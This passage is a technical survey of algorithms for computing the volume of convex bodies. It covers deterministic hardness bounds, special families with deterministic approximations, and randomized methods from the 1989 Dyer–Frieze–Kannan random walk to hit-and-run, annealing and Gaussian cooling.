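In 100 dimensions, a deterministic algorithm that makes a trillion oracle queries cannot distinguish the unit ball from a body with less than 10⁻¹⁸ of its volume. Its answer is therefore wrong by a factor of at least 10⁹ for one of the two. Oracles usually come with a guarantee that the body contains a ball of some known size, since otherwise the body could be arbitrarily thin. Adding the 2n points at distance 1 along the axes to the convex hull that forms the smaller body satisfies this guarantee and barely changes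 the bound.

Bárány and Füredi (1987), in *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, proved a much stronger bound. If an algorithm returns a lower and an upper bound on the volume in polynomial time, the upper bound is at least (cn/log n)ⁿ times the lower one for some convex body, where c is a constant. They improved Elekes's argument in two places:

- They showed that the hull of polynomially many points fills only about (log n/n)ⁿᐟ² of the ball, up to a factor of the form Cⁿ, which for large n is far less than m/2ⁿ.
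- They compared the hull with a larger body than the ball. This is its polar, the polytope cut out by hyperplanes that touch the ball in the directions of the queries. By a theorem of Bourgain and Milman, the polar exceeds the ball by roughly the factor by which the hull falls short of it.

Their bound holds even if the oracle also returns, for each query, the two points where the line through the origin and the queried point meets the body's boundary, with a supporting hyperplane at each.

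Deterministic algorithms come close to this limit. Bárány and Füredi describe one by László Lovász that finds an ellipsoid inside the body such that enlarging it (n + 1)√n times covers the body. Enlarging by a factor s multiplies volume by sⁿ, so the upper bound on the body's volume is ((n + 1)√n)ⁿ times the lower bound. For bodies symmetric about the origin, the ratio is only nⁿ. Gritzmann and Klee give a method with a ratio of about n! for any convex body. These ratios and the Bárány–Füredi bound all have the form exp(O(n log n)), meaning e to the power of at most a constant times n log n. Even a nearly optimal ratio is very poor in practice, since 10! is already over 3.6 million.

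Deterministic algorithms can approximate volume more closely if they are allowed exponential time. In 2013, Daniel Dadush and Santosh Vempala gave one that approximates the volume of a symmetric body within a factor of (1 + ε)ⁿ in (1/ε)ᴼ⁽ⁿ⁾ time. For ε = 0.1 and n = 10, the factor is about 2.6.

### Explicit polytopes, where the question is open

Elekes's argument depends on replacing one body with another without changing any of the oracle's answers. This is impossible when the polytope is given explicitly, because polytopes with different volumes have different inequalities, and the algorithm can read them. For example, Bárány and Füredi's polar has only polynomially many facets, so anyone who saw the list of facets would know that the body is not a ball.

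Even so, nobody has found a way to use the list to get a better guarantee for general polytopes. *Deterministically Approximating the Volume of a Kostka Polytope* (Narayanan and Srivastava, 2025) reports that the best approximation factor known for general explicit polytopes in deterministic polynomial time is still exp(O(n log n)), the same as for a body accessible only through an oracle. *Computing Gaussian and exponential integrals in R^n* (Barvinok, 2026) also treats efficient deterministic algorithms for polyhedra as a possibility that the oracle bounds don't rule out.

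The natural target is an approximation factor that grows more slowly than exponentially in the dimension n, because the same algorithm could then be used to reach a smaller factor. The product of k copies of a polytope P is the polytope of all lists of k points from P. It has nk dimensions, k times as many inequalities as P, and volume vol(P)ᵏ. If an algorithm is accurate within a factor of exp(√n) in n dimensions, it finds vol(P)ᵏ within exp(√(nk)), and taking the k-th root gives vol(P) within exp(√(n/k)). For n = 100, using 10,000 copies reduces the factor from about 22,000 to 1.105. This method doesn't improve a factor of the form Cⁿ, because the k-th root of Cⁿᵏ is Cⁿ.

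There is good reason to expect that an efficient deterministic method exists. Randomized algorithms have approximated volume efficiently since 1989, and complexity theorists widely conjecture that any yes-or-no question with an efficient randomized algorithm also has an efficient deterministic one. The version of the conjecture needed here also covers questions with borderline cases, where either answer is acceptable, such as whether the volume of an explicit polytope is at least t or at most t/(1 + ε). A randomized approximation algorithm can answer this question reliably. If a deterministic algorithm could too, binary search on log t would approximate the volume. A proof that explicit polytopes have no efficient deterministic approximation would therefore refute this version of the conjecture. The conjecture does not conflict with the bounds of Elekes and of Bárány and Füredi, because it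 concerns problems whose whole input the algorithm can read.

### Families with good deterministic approximations

Approximating a volume can be much easier than computing it exactly. When one linear inequality cuts a cube, computing the exact volume of the remaining part is #P-hard, but in 2016 Ei Ando and Shuji Kijima published a deterministic algorithm that approximates it within any factor 1 + ε, in time polynomial in the input length and 1/ε. The volume is the probability that a random point x of the cube satisfies a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b. The algorithm builds up the distribution of this sum one coordinate at a time, simplifying it at each step to keep its description short. The method extends to a fixed number k of inequalities with non-negative coefficients, in time roughly (n²/ε)ᵏ⁺¹.

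In May 2026, Gunluk extended such guarantees to curved constraints. Her algorithm handles a cube cut by a fixed number of constraints of the form f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≤ b, where each fⱼ is non-negative, non-decreasing and convex. Examples are linear inequalities with non-negative coefficients and balls such as x₁² + … + xₙ² ≤ b. The algorithm enlarges the body, approximately counts the integer points in it, and divides the count by the factor by which the volume grew. If the enlarged body extends at least a distance ℓ along every axis, replacing it with the unit cubes at its integer points overstates the volume by a factor of at most (1 + 2n√n/ℓ)ⁿ. To guarantee that this step adds at most 10% error in ten dimensions, ℓ must be about 6,600. The enlarged cube then contains around 10³⁸ integer points, which is too many to list, so she adapts deterministic counting methods for knapsack problems.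 With k constraints, the running time contains a factor of nᴼ⁽ᵏ²⁾, so k must be small.

The counting step requires non-negative coefficients. Gunluk shows that with arbitrary signs it can be NP-hard to tell whether a set of integer points contains anything besides the origin, so no efficient method can approximate the set's size unless P = NP. A single inequality can be handled by replacing xᵢ with 1 − xᵢ wherever xᵢ has a negative coefficient, which reverses the coefficient's sign. With several inequalities, a replacement that removes a negative coefficient from one can introduce a negative coefficient in another. These results generally don't apply to the linear regions of a ReLU network, because those regions have many inequalities with coefficients of both signs.

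Alexander Barvinok and Mark Rudelson dropped the condition on signs but accepted a larger error. They estimate the volume of the set of points with non-negative coordinates that satisfy ℓ linear equations, to within a factor of exp(O(ℓ)). Any polytope with m inequalities in n dimensions can be written in this form, with ℓ = m − n, by using as coordinates the m amounts by which a point satisfies the inequalities. The estimate is useful when ℓ is small, but for an ACAS Xu region ℓ is 310 − 5 = 305.

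Narayanan and Srivastava approximated the volume of Kostka polytopes to within a subexponential factor. Each point of a Kostka polytope is a triangle of numbers, with n in the top row, n − 1 in the next and so on down to one, where every number lies between the two above it. The top row and all the row sums are fixed, which leaves (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 dimensions, or 171 for n = 20. Up to a known constant, the volume is the probability density of a given diagonal for a random Hermitian matrix whose eigenvalues are the top row.

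Their algorithm minimizes a function of only n variables, built from a ratio of two determinants, and they proved upper and lower bounds on the volume in terms of the minimum. The method is efficient because finding the minimum is a convex optimization problem. If the top row consists of distinct integers that grow at most polynomially with n, and the diagonal is integral and not an extreme case, the error factor is exp(O(n log n)), or about exp(O(√D log D)) in terms of the polytope's dimension D. The product trick does not directly improve this factor, because a product of Kostka polytopes is generally not another Kostka polytope.

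Barvinok's paper, revised in August 2026, covers perturbed cross-polytopes. The ordinary cross-polytope is the set where |x₁| + … + |xₙ| ≤ 1. Barvinok adds small terms to the left-hand side, each of which depends on a few coordinates and doubles when the point moves twice as far from the origin. If Ψ(x) is the new left-hand side, the volume is the integral of e^(−Ψ(x)) over the whole space, divided by n!. He multiplies the added terms by a complex number z and proves that the integral is never zero while |z| stays below a bound slightly above 1. The logarithm of the integral is therefore analytic in that region, and the first few terms of its Taylor series at z = 0 give an accurate value at z = 1. The number of terms needed for error ε grows like log(n/ε). When the individual integrals are manageable, as they are for suitable piecewise linear terms, the running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning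 that the exponent grows like a logarithm.

Some of these bodies are not convex, which is unusual for a volume algorithm with a guarantee. But the perturbations must be very small. Barvinok's conditions keep their total below 1/72 of |x₁| + … + |xₙ|, so the body always lies between two cross-polytopes whose sizes differ by less than 3%. In 100 dimensions, this alone determines the volume within a factor of about 16, and the algorithm reduces that factor to 1 + ε. *Volume of quasi-homogeneous sublevel sets* (2026) also gives deterministic algorithms for sets that may be non-convex or in several pieces. A single polynomial inequality defines each of those sets, whereas a violating region is given as a union of polytopes.

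## The first randomized algorithms, 1989 to 1997

A simple way to estimate a body's volume is to enclose the body in a box, pick uniformly random points in the box, and multiply the box's volume by the fraction of points that land in the body. This works well in the plane, where a disc fills 79% of the square around it. But a ball fills only about 0.25% of its box in 10 dimensions, and about 2.5 parts in 100 million in 20 dimensions. If the body fills a fraction q of the box, an estimate with a typical error of 10% takes about 100/q points, which is four billion for the 20-dimensional ball. In 50 dimensions, it would take more than 10²⁷ points to expect one to land in the ball.

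Other containers have the same problem. The smallest ball around a 20-dimensional cube has about 250,000 times the cube's volume, and an algorithm with only a membership oracle cannot determine in advance which container would fit the body closely.

### A chain of bodies

*A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 1989) gave the first algorithm to approximate the volume of any convex body in polynomial time. The algorithm replaces the one tiny fraction with a product of many moderate ones. Its chain of bodies is easiest to follow in the form used in *Random Walks and an O∗(n⁵) Volume Algorithm for Convex Bodies* (Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits, 1997).

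Suppose that the body K contains the ball of radius r around the origin and lies inside the ball of radius R. Let Kᵢ be the part of K within distance 2ⁱᐟⁿ · r of the origin. K₀ is then the small ball, whose volume is given by a formula. The radius grows by a factor of 2¹ᐟⁿ at each step, so it reaches R after m = n log₂(R/r) steps, rounded up, and Kₘ is the whole of K. Therefore

vol(K) = vol(K₀) · [vol(K₁)/vol(K₀)] · [vol(K₂)/vol(K₁)] ⋯ [vol(Kₘ)/vol(Kₘ₋₁)].

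Each ratio in brackets is at least 1, because Kᵢ contains Kᵢ₋₁. It is also at most 2, because shrinking Kᵢ towards the origin by a factor of 2¹ᐟⁿ halves its volume, and the shrunken copy fits inside Kᵢ₋₁. The copy lies in K, since K is convex and contains the origin, and it also lies in the next smaller ball. So if an algorithm can draw uniform points from Kᵢ, at least half of them will land in Kᵢ₋₁ on average, and counting those that do gives a good estimate of the ratio.

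The number of phases, m, depends on how elongated the body is. Dyer and colleagues first apply a linear transformation, found with the ellipsoid method, that makes K contain the unit ball and fit inside a ball of radius √n(n + 1). They correct for the change in volume at the end. In 20 dimensions, the transformed body needs at most 132 phases. A 20-dimensional cube needs only 44 phases and no transformation, because its R/r is √20.

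Small errors in the ratios can build up in the product. If all 44 estimates for the cube were 1% too high, the product would be 55% too high. Dyer and colleagues guarded against this worst case by estimating every ratio to within a small fraction of ε/m, which takes on the order of m²/ε² points per phase. But independent errors partly cancel. Their squares add, so 44 errors of typically 1% produce a total error of about 6.6%. About m/ε² points per phase are then enough, or m²/ε² altogether.

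For the cube and a typical error of 10%, this means 4,400 points in each of 44 phases, or 193,600 in total. The box method needed four billion points to estimate the same ratio between the volumes of the cube and the ball inside it. However, uniform points in Kᵢ are harder to generate than uniform points in a box, which can be drawn one coordinate at a time.

### Walking to a random point

Dyer and colleagues used a random walk to draw a nearly uniform point. They divided space into small cubes with side length 1/(20n⁵ᐟ²), about 0.00003 in 20 dimensions. At each step, the walk stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it picks one of the 2n neighbouring cubes at random and moves there if it meets a slightly enlarged and smoothed copy of the body. After many steps, the algorithm picks a random point in the current cube and keeps it if it lies in the body.

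The walk is as likely to step from one cube to its neighbour as to step back. If it starts out equally likely to be in any cube, it therefore stays that way, and from any other start its distribution approaches the uniform one. (The pauses prevent it from alternating for ever between two halves of the grid, like the black and white squares of a chessboard.)

Because the cubes are small, crossing the body takes on the order of n⁴ steps even in a straight line, and a random walk needs roughly the square of that. Dyer and colleagues concluded that no better analysis could bring their walk below about n⁸ steps.

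The ball walk, which Lovász analysed soon afterwards, does not use a grid. At each step, it picks a uniformly random point in a ball of small radius s around the current point. It moves there if the point lies in the body and otherwise stays where it is. A large s allows longer moves, but many of the chosen points then fall outside the body. If the body contains the unit ball and s = 1/√n, a step attempted from a uniformly random point in the body stays inside it with probability at least 1/2.

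Some starting points are much worse than average. At a corner of a 20-dimensional cube, only about one attempted step in a million succeeds. The ball walk therefore needs a warm start, a starting distribution already close to uniform. *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) describes this dependence as unavoidable. The chain of bodies provides the warm start. Because Kᵢ₋₁ fills at least half of Kᵢ, a point drawn almost uniformly from Kᵢ₋₁ is a good place to start the walk in Kᵢ.

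### Conductance and narrow necks

A walk's mixing time is the number of steps it takes for its distribution to get close to uniform. The algorithm runs in polynomial time only if the mixing time grows polynomially with n, even though the number of grid cubes grows exponentially.

If two unit squares are joined by a corridor 0.1 long and 0.01 wide, a random walk with steps of at most 0.01 can cross the middle of the corridor only from within 0.01 of it. The points that close on the left have a total area of 0.0001, so a walk that starts at a random point in the left half has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing on its first step. The probability that it has still not crossed after 1,000 steps is at least 90%.

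Conductance measures the worst such bottleneck. The conductance Φ is the smallest probability, over all sets S that fill at most half of the body, that a walk at a uniformly random point of S leaves S in one step. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum proved in 1988 that if the walk stays put with probability 1/2 at each step, its distance from uniform after t steps shrinks at least as fast as (1 − Φ²/2)ᵗ. The mixing time therefore grows at most like 1/Φ², up to a factor that depends on the starting distribution.

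A convex body has no narrow necks, and an isoperimetric inequality makes this precise. If a surface of area A cuts a convex body of diameter D into two parts, then

A ≥ (2/D) · (volume of the smaller part).

In two dimensions, "area" means length and "volume" means area. If a convex shape had the same width and area as the two squares and their corridor, any cut dividing it into equal halves would be at least 0.85 long. The cut across the corridor is only 0.01 long, which is possible only because the shape is not convex. Cutting a long thin cylinder across the middle shows that the constant 2 is the best possible.

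Dyer and colleagues suspected that an inequality of this kind held but had no proof. They instead used a theorem from differential geometry about smooth curved surfaces, so they had to smooth the body. A year later, Lovász and Simonovits, in *The Mixing Rate of Markov Chains, an Isoperimetric Inequality*, proved the inequality with 1/D in place of 2/D.

Their proof separates the two parts with a layer at least t thick and shows that the smaller part has at most D/t times the layer's volume. Suppose a body violates this inequality. Some hyperplane halves both parts at once, and at least one side of it contains no more than half of the layer, so that side is a smaller body that also violates the inequality. Repeating the cut produces thinner and thinner bodies that end up as needles. Because the original body is convex, a needle's cross-sections never shrink and then grow again along its length.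 The layer's cross-sections are therefore at least as large as those of one of the two parts. That part is at most D/t times as long as the layer, so it has at most D/t times the layer's volume, which contradicts the assumed violation.

The inequality leads to a bound on the conductance of the ball walk. In n dimensions, a random step of length s moves only about s/√n in any particular direction, so most crossings of a cut start in a layer about s/√n thick. By the inequality, this layer contains at least about a fraction s/(R√n) of the smaller part, where R is the radius of the ball around the body. Kannan and colleagues proved a bound of this form for the walk that counts only successful steps. Its distance from uniform falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 800n(R/s)² steps, or every 800n²R² steps when s = 1/√n.

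### From n²³ to n⁵

The first algorithm was efficient only in theory. Ignoring logarithms, it ran about n phases, sampled n² points in each, and took n²⁰ steps per point, for a total of n²³ steps. The bound on the mixing time also contained a constant of 10¹⁷. In 20 dimensions, the proof required more than 10⁴¹ steps for a single point, although Dyer and colleagues suggested running the walk for far fewer in practice.

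Sources give different exponents for this algorithm because they count different operations. Each of the n²³ steps involves a convex optimization problem to decide whether the next cube meets the enlarged body. Lovász and Simonovits put the total at about n²⁷ membership tests, while *Simulated Annealing in Convex Bodies and an O∗(n⁴) Volume Algorithm* (Lovász and Vempala, 2003) gives an exponent of about 26.

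The table shows how the complexity fell over the next eight years, ignoring logarithmic factors and for a fixed ε. From the second row on, the figures are numbers of oracle calls.

| Year | Algorithm | Cost | Main new idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Dyer, Frieze and Kannan | n²³ | Chain of bodies, grid walk |
| 1990 | Lovász and Simonovits | n¹⁶ | Isoperimetric inequality that needs no smoothing |
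| 1990 | Applegate and Kannan | n¹⁰ | Smooth function in place of a sharp boundary |
| 1991 | Lovász | n¹⁰ | Ball walk |
| 1991 | Dyer and Frieze | n⁸ | Near-independence of errors |
| 1993 | Lovász and Simonovits | n⁷ | Smoother functions, approximate rounding |
| 1997 | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | n⁵ | Isotropic position, separate treatment of wasted steps |

The 1990 algorithm of Lovász and Simonovits also used a weaker form of conductance that ignores very small sets. A few grid points near a sharp corner may be almost cut off from the rest, but they matter little if the walk is unlikely to start there.

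David Applegate and Ravi Kannan avoided the trouble at the boundary in another way. The volume of K is the integral of the function that equals 1 on K and 0 elsewhere, and they replaced this function with one that falls off gradually. Their walk follows the Metropolis rule. It always accepts a step to a point where the function is larger, and it accepts a step to a point where the function is smaller with probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to the function's integral there. They also fitted the body between two cubes instead of two balls, which reduced the ratio of outer to inner size from n³ᐟ² to n. The running time includes the square of this ratio as a factor, so the change saved a factor of n.

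The 1993 algorithm required only that the integral of its function be close to the volume of K, so the function itself didn't have to resemble K. It also relaxed the rounding, requiring only that two thirds of the unit ball lie in K and two thirds of K lie in a ball of radius R. Its complexity was about n⁵R². Every convex body can be rounded to R = n, which gives n⁷. Polytopes with polynomially many facets allow a smaller R, which reduces the complexity to n⁶, or to n⁵ if they are also symmetric about a point.

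Kannan and colleagues reduced both factors in n⁵R². They first analysed the ball walk as if every step succeeded, then bounded the number of wasted steps separately, which reduced n⁵R² to n⁴R². The points reached by successful steps alone are not uniformly distributed, because the walk lands more often on points from which the next step is likely to stay inside the body. The algorithm corrects for this when it estimates the ratios.

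The remaining reduction came from putting the body in isotropic position, where a uniform random point has mean zero and variance one in every direction. The point's squared length is then n on average, so almost all of the body lies within a small multiple of √n of the origin. Cutting off the rest changes the volume very little and makes R about √n, so n⁴R² becomes n⁵.

To find this position, one can draw about n² random points, compute their mean and covariances, and apply the transformation that makes the sample isotropic. But efficient sampling requires a body that is already fairly round, so the algorithm alternates between sampling and rounding. Each iteration makes the part of the body within distance 10n of the origin nearly isotropic, which at least halves the radius of the whole body until that radius is down to 10n. The number of iterations is logarithmic, and the rounding as a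 whole also takes about n⁵ steps.

Kannan and colleagues hoped that n⁵ was on the borderline of practical use. Later algorithms need much less computation. *Thin-Shell Stability of Gaussian Cooling* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) gives an algorithm that draws a point from a nearly isotropic body, without a warm start, in about n²·⁵ oracle calls.

### The price of another digit

The full bound of Kannan and colleagues on the running time is n⁵/ε² times logarithmic factors. One more correct decimal digit means dividing ε by 10, which multiplies the bound by about 100. Ten more digits multiply it by about 10²⁰. The bound is thus polynomial in n and 1/ε, but not in the number of correct digits.

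The reason for this is the counting of hits, since the error of an estimated fraction falls only as the inverse square root of the number of points. The random walk is not responsible, because its distance from uniform shrinks exponentially and each further digit of sampling accuracy adds only a fixed number of steps.

An algorithm whose running time was polynomial in the number of digits of accuracy would be a great surprise, since it could count the valid orders of n tasks. That count is a whole number no larger than n!, and it equals n! times the volume of the order polytope, so a volume with relative error below 1/(2 · n!) determines it exactly. That accuracy takes only about n log n digits, so the algorithm would solve a #P-hard problem efficiently, with a small probability of error. For 20 tasks, the 1/ε² in the actual bound would be over 10³⁷. A rough count takes much less computation,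 and Dyer and colleagues noted that their algorithm provides one.

### Where randomness provably helps

Given a membership oracle, a randomized algorithm can approximate the volume of a convex body to within a factor of 1 ± ε in polynomial time. The bounds of Elekes and of Bárány and Füredi show that no deterministic algorithm can do this. Randomness therefore provably helps in computing volume, though the proof applies only to the oracle model.

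Randomization helps because it makes the queries unpredictable. Elekes could build his small body around the m query points only because a deterministic algorithm always queries the same points when the body is a ball. A randomized algorithm queries different points on each run. A body fixed in advance that fills at most m/2ⁿ of the ball will miss almost all random points of the ball, so the algorithm can quickly tell the body from the ball using the oracle's answers.

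Bollobás points out that this improvement is possible only if the algorithm is allowed to fail sometimes. Dyer and colleagues guarantee an estimate within the allowed error with probability at least 3/4, and taking the median of repeated runs makes failure rare. With 25 independent runs, the median can fall outside the allowed error only if at least 13 of the estimates do, which happens with a probability of at most about 0.3%.

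## Hit-and-run, annealing and Gaussian cooling, 1984 to 2018

The ball walk gets stuck in corners because it attempts steps of the same size everywhere. Hit-and-run adapts its step size to the body. At each step, it chooses a uniformly random line through the current point and moves to a uniformly random point on the part of that line inside the body. Kook and Vempala credit the walk to Boneh and Golan in 1979 and, independently, to Smith in 1984. Smith also proved that its long-run distribution is uniform.

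### One step in a polytope

For a polytope, finding the chord takes a single pass through the inequalities aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ. Let x be the current point and u the direction of the line. The point x + αu satisfies the i-th inequality if α(aᵢ·u) ≤ bᵢ − aᵢ·x. The right-hand side is the slack, the amount by which x itself satisfies the inequality. If aᵢ·u is positive, dividing by it gives an upper limit on α, and if aᵢ·u is negative, it gives a lower limit. The ends of the chord are the tightest limits:

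α⁺ = min (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)/(aᵢ·u) over the rows with aᵢ·u > 0,

α⁻ = max (bᵢ − aᵢ·x)/(aᵢ·u) over the rows with aᵢ·u < 0.

Take Lawrence's pentagon again, with the walk at x = (2, 1) and the direction u = (1, 1).

| Inequality | Slack | aᵢ·u | Limit on α |
|---|---|---|---|
| −x₁ ≤ 0 | 2 | −1 | α ≥ −2 |
| −x₂ ≤ 0 | 1 | −1 | α ≥ −1 |
| x₂ ≤ 4 | 3 | 1 | α ≤ 3 |
| −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2 | 3 | 0 | none |
| 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 15 | 7 | 5 | α ≤ 1.4 |

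The chord runs from (1, 0) at α = −1 to (3.4, 2.4) at α = 1.4. The walk draws α uniformly between these limits. If it draws 0.5, it moves to (2.5, 1.5). For a body with only a membership oracle, a binary search along the line finds the chord's ends.

Coordinate hit-and-run, which dates from 1971, moves only along lines parallel to the axes. From (2, 1) it moves either horizontally, on the chord from (0, 1) to (13/3, 1), or vertically, on the chord from (2, 0) to (2, 4). Its steps need less arithmetic because aᵢ·u is a single entry of the row aᵢ. In *A Fast and Practical Method to Estimate Volumes of Convex Polytopes*, Ge, Ma and Zhang (2014) timed ten million steps of each walk in 40 dimensions with 80 inequalities. The coordinate version took 27 seconds and the ordinary version took 61. For decades, only the ordinary version had a proof of polynomial mixing time, but proofs for the coordinate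 version came in the 2020s.

### Starting in a corner

Lovász (1999), in *Hit-and-run mixes fast*, proved that hit-and-run mixes in about n²R²/r² steps from a warm start if the body contains a ball of radius r and lies in a ball of radius R. With r = 1, the bound is n²R², like that for the ball walk. He also showed that no better bound in terms of n, R and r is possible.

A long cylinder whose cross-section is a unit ball shows where n²R² comes from. In high dimension, most of the cylinder's volume is close to its wall, so a typical chord is about 1/√n long. A random direction also has a component of about 1/√n along the axis. A typical step therefore moves about 1/n along the cylinder, and a random walk needs about n²R² such steps to cover a distance R.

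Lovász and Vempala (2005), in *Hit-and-Run from a Corner*, removed the need for a warm start. Let M be the largest factor by which the density of the starting distribution exceeds the uniform density. They proved that after

10¹⁰ · (n²R²/r²) · ln(M/ε)

steps, the probability of finding the walk in any given part of the body differs from the uniform probability by less than ε. The ball walk's mixing time can grow in proportion to M, whereas this bound grows only with its logarithm. That matters when the walk starts from a single point at distance d from the boundary. After one step, M can be roughly as large as (R/d)ⁿ, but its logarithm is only n·ln(R/d). The bound for a single starting point is accordingly about n³R²/r² steps, times a logarithm of R/d. Starting ten times closer to the boundary adds the same number of steps each time.

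Near the tip of a narrow cone, the ball walk can stay in place for exponentially many steps. Hit-and-run moves at every step, though only a tiny distance at first. Its steps soon grow because it tends to drift towards the base, where the chords are longer.

Lovász and Vempala proved that this happens in every convex body by bounding the conductance of all sets, however small. Earlier proofs had bounded it only for large sets, so they needed a warm start. The new proof uses an isoperimetric inequality based on an average distance between two parts of the body. The usual inequalities use the smallest distance, which can be tiny even when the parts are far apart almost everywhere.

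### Annealing: one body, many densities

A chain of nested bodies needs about n phases because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is near its surface. In 100 dimensions, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.7% of the radius. If the radius grows by a fraction much larger than 1/n in one phase, hardly any random points of the larger body land in the smaller one.

Lovász and Vempala avoided this limit in 2003 by keeping the body fixed and changing the density from which they sample. They first add a dimension, with coordinate x₀, and build a "pencil" whose cross-section is the given body and whose sharpened tip is at x₀ = 0. They sample from the pencil with density proportional to e^(−ax₀). When a is 2n, almost all the weight is near the tip, where the pencil is a simple cone, so a formula gives the integral of e^(−ax₀). As a falls towards zero, the density becomes nearly uniform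 and the integral approaches the pencil's volume. One more round of sampling converts this to the volume of the original body.

The name comes from simulated annealing, an optimization method that gradually lowers a "temperature" to concentrate a random walk on good solutions. Here the temperature is 1/a and rises instead of falling.

Each phase multiplies a by 1 − 1/√n. On a cone, x₀ has mean (n + 1)/a and standard deviation √(n + 1)/a, so its relative spread is about 1/√n. Changing a by that fraction moves the distribution by about its own width, and the old and new distributions still overlap well. About √n phases are therefore enough, up to a logarithmic factor. For an error of 10% and a body with R/r = √n, the numbers of phases compare as follows.

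| Dimension | Nested bodies | Annealing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 333 | 139 |
| 10,000 | 66,439 | 2,303 |

The algorithm connects consecutive phases, with parameters a and a′, by estimating the ratio Z(a′)/Z(a), where Z(a) is the integral of e^(−ax₀) over the pencil. It draws points from the density with parameter a and averages Y = e^((a − a′)x₀) over them. The mean of Y is exactly this ratio. On a cone in 100 dimensions, the ratio is about 42,000. With nested bodies, a ratio that large would require about 42,000 points for each expected hit. But the standard deviation of Y is only about 1.6 times its mean, so 250 independent points estimate the ratio to within about 10%. So few points are enough because, with a smooth density, every point contributes to the average, whereas a point in a nested body is either a hit or a miss.

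The errors of √n phases combine, so each phase needs about √n/ε² points. The total is about n/ε² points at n³ steps each, or n⁴ steps for fixed ε. The algorithm appeared in a journal in 2006.

Annealing also relies on hit-and-run working from a poor start. Each phase starts from the previous phase's points, but in the example above the old density can be 42,000 times the new one near the tip, so a bound that grows in proportion to M would be useless. Such points are rare, however, and Lovász and Vempala proved that the ratio of old to new density is at most 4 on average over the old distribution, which is enough for hit-and-run.

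### Gaussian cooling

Cousins and Vempala (2014), in *Gaussian Cooling and O∗(n³) Algorithms for Volume and Gaussian Volume*, reduced the complexity from n⁴ to n³ for well-rounded bodies. A body is well-rounded if it contains the unit ball and the mean squared distance of its points from the origin is at most a constant times n. The journal version appeared in 2018.

The algorithm needs no pencil. Its densities on the body K are proportional to

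fᵢ(x) = exp(−|x|²/(2σᵢ²)),

which is a Gaussian restricted to K. It starts with σ² = 1/(4n). A typical point of this Gaussian is about 1/2 from the origin, so nearly all of its weight lies in the unit ball, and its integral is almost exactly (2πσ²)ⁿᐟ². The algorithm then widens the Gaussian. If K lies in a ball of radius C√n, the rule for each phase is:

- While σ² is at most 1, multiply it by 1 + 1/n.
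- After that, multiply it by 1 + σ²/(2C²n).
- Once σ² exceeds C²n, switch to the uniform distribution.

In each phase, the algorithm draws k points X₁, …, X_k from the current density and computes

W = (1/k) · Σ fᵢ₊₁(Xⱼ)/fᵢ(Xⱼ), summed over j = 1, …, k.

The mean of W is the integral of fᵢ₊₁ over K divided by the integral of fᵢ. The volume estimate is the starting integral multiplied by the W's from all phases.

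Cousins and Vempala sample using the ball walk with the Metropolis rule. Restricting a Gaussian to a convex body never increases its variance in any direction, so the narrowest bottleneck depends on σ and not on the size of the body. They proved that the walk needs about n² steps per point while σ² is at most 1, and about σ²n² steps once σ² exceeds 1.

Multiplying σ² by 1 + 1/n in every phase would be too slow. Near the end, σ² is about n, so each point takes n³ steps, and doubling σ² once more would take about n phases, for a total of n⁴ steps. The accelerated rule uses fewer phases as each phase takes more steps. In 100 dimensions with C = 1, it takes σ² from 50 past 100 in three phases, whereas the fixed rule would take 70.

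The larger steps are safe because |x|² is at most C²n for every point x in K, so one accelerated phase changes the exponent |x|²/(2σ²) by at most 1/4. Every ratio fᵢ₊₁(x)/fᵢ(x) therefore lies between 1 and 1.29. This narrow range keeps the variance of the ratios small, and it makes the old distribution a warm start for the new one even by the ball walk's strict standard.

The table compares the work of the three algorithms for a well-rounded body, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on ε. The last row covers all the phases in a single doubling of σ², and there are only about log n doublings.

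| Algorithm | Phases | Points per phase | Steps per point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested bodies, 1997 | n | n | n³ | n⁵ |
| Annealing, 2003 | √n | √n | n³ | n⁴ |
| Gaussian cooling, σ² ≤ 1 | n | 1 | n² | n³ |
| Gaussian cooling, σ² > 1 | n/σ² | 1 | σ²n² | n³ |

The same method estimates the Gaussian volume of a body, which is the probability that a standard Gaussian point lands in it. This takes about n³ steps for any convex body that contains the unit ball around the origin, even one that is not well-rounded. Gaussian volume is the relevant measure when a network's inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, as in the ACAS Xu tests of Li and colleagues.

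### Rounding

All these bounds get worse for long, thin bodies. If a body is 1,000 times longer than it is wide, the factor R²/r² is about a million. As in the earlier algorithms, the solution is to round the body first with a linear transformation T, then compute the original volume as vol(K) = vol(TK)/|det T|.

Like Kannan and colleagues, Lovász and Vempala alternate between sampling and rounding, but they need only about n random points at each stage. They round the part of the body within distance 2 of the origin, then the part within distance 4, and so on, which takes about n⁴ steps in total. For a body that was not already well-rounded, rounding therefore took more steps than the rest of the n³ volume algorithm, and the whole computation still took about n⁴ steps. Later work reduced the number of steps needed for rounding.

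The program in *A practical volume algorithm* (Cousins and Vempala, 2015) uses a simpler method. It runs 8n³ steps of hit-and-run, finds the directions in which the visited points spread out most, and shrinks the body along them. It repeats this until no direction is more than about twice as wide as the narrowest. The walk does not have to cover the whole body in each round. In a box 10⁹ long and 1 wide in every other direction, it might cover a stretch only about 20 long. Shrinking the box's length by that factor leaves it 5 × 10⁷ long, and about seven rounds make it nearly a cube.

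### Programs and their measured performance

The step counts required by the proofs are far too large to use in practice. For a 10-dimensional cube of side 2, the 2005 theorem requires more than 10¹³ steps for one random point. The pseudocode for Gaussian cooling calls for at least 10¹⁶n² steps per point. According to Cousins and Vempala, the first implementation of the n⁴ algorithm, reported in 2012, could handle cubes only up to dimension 9.

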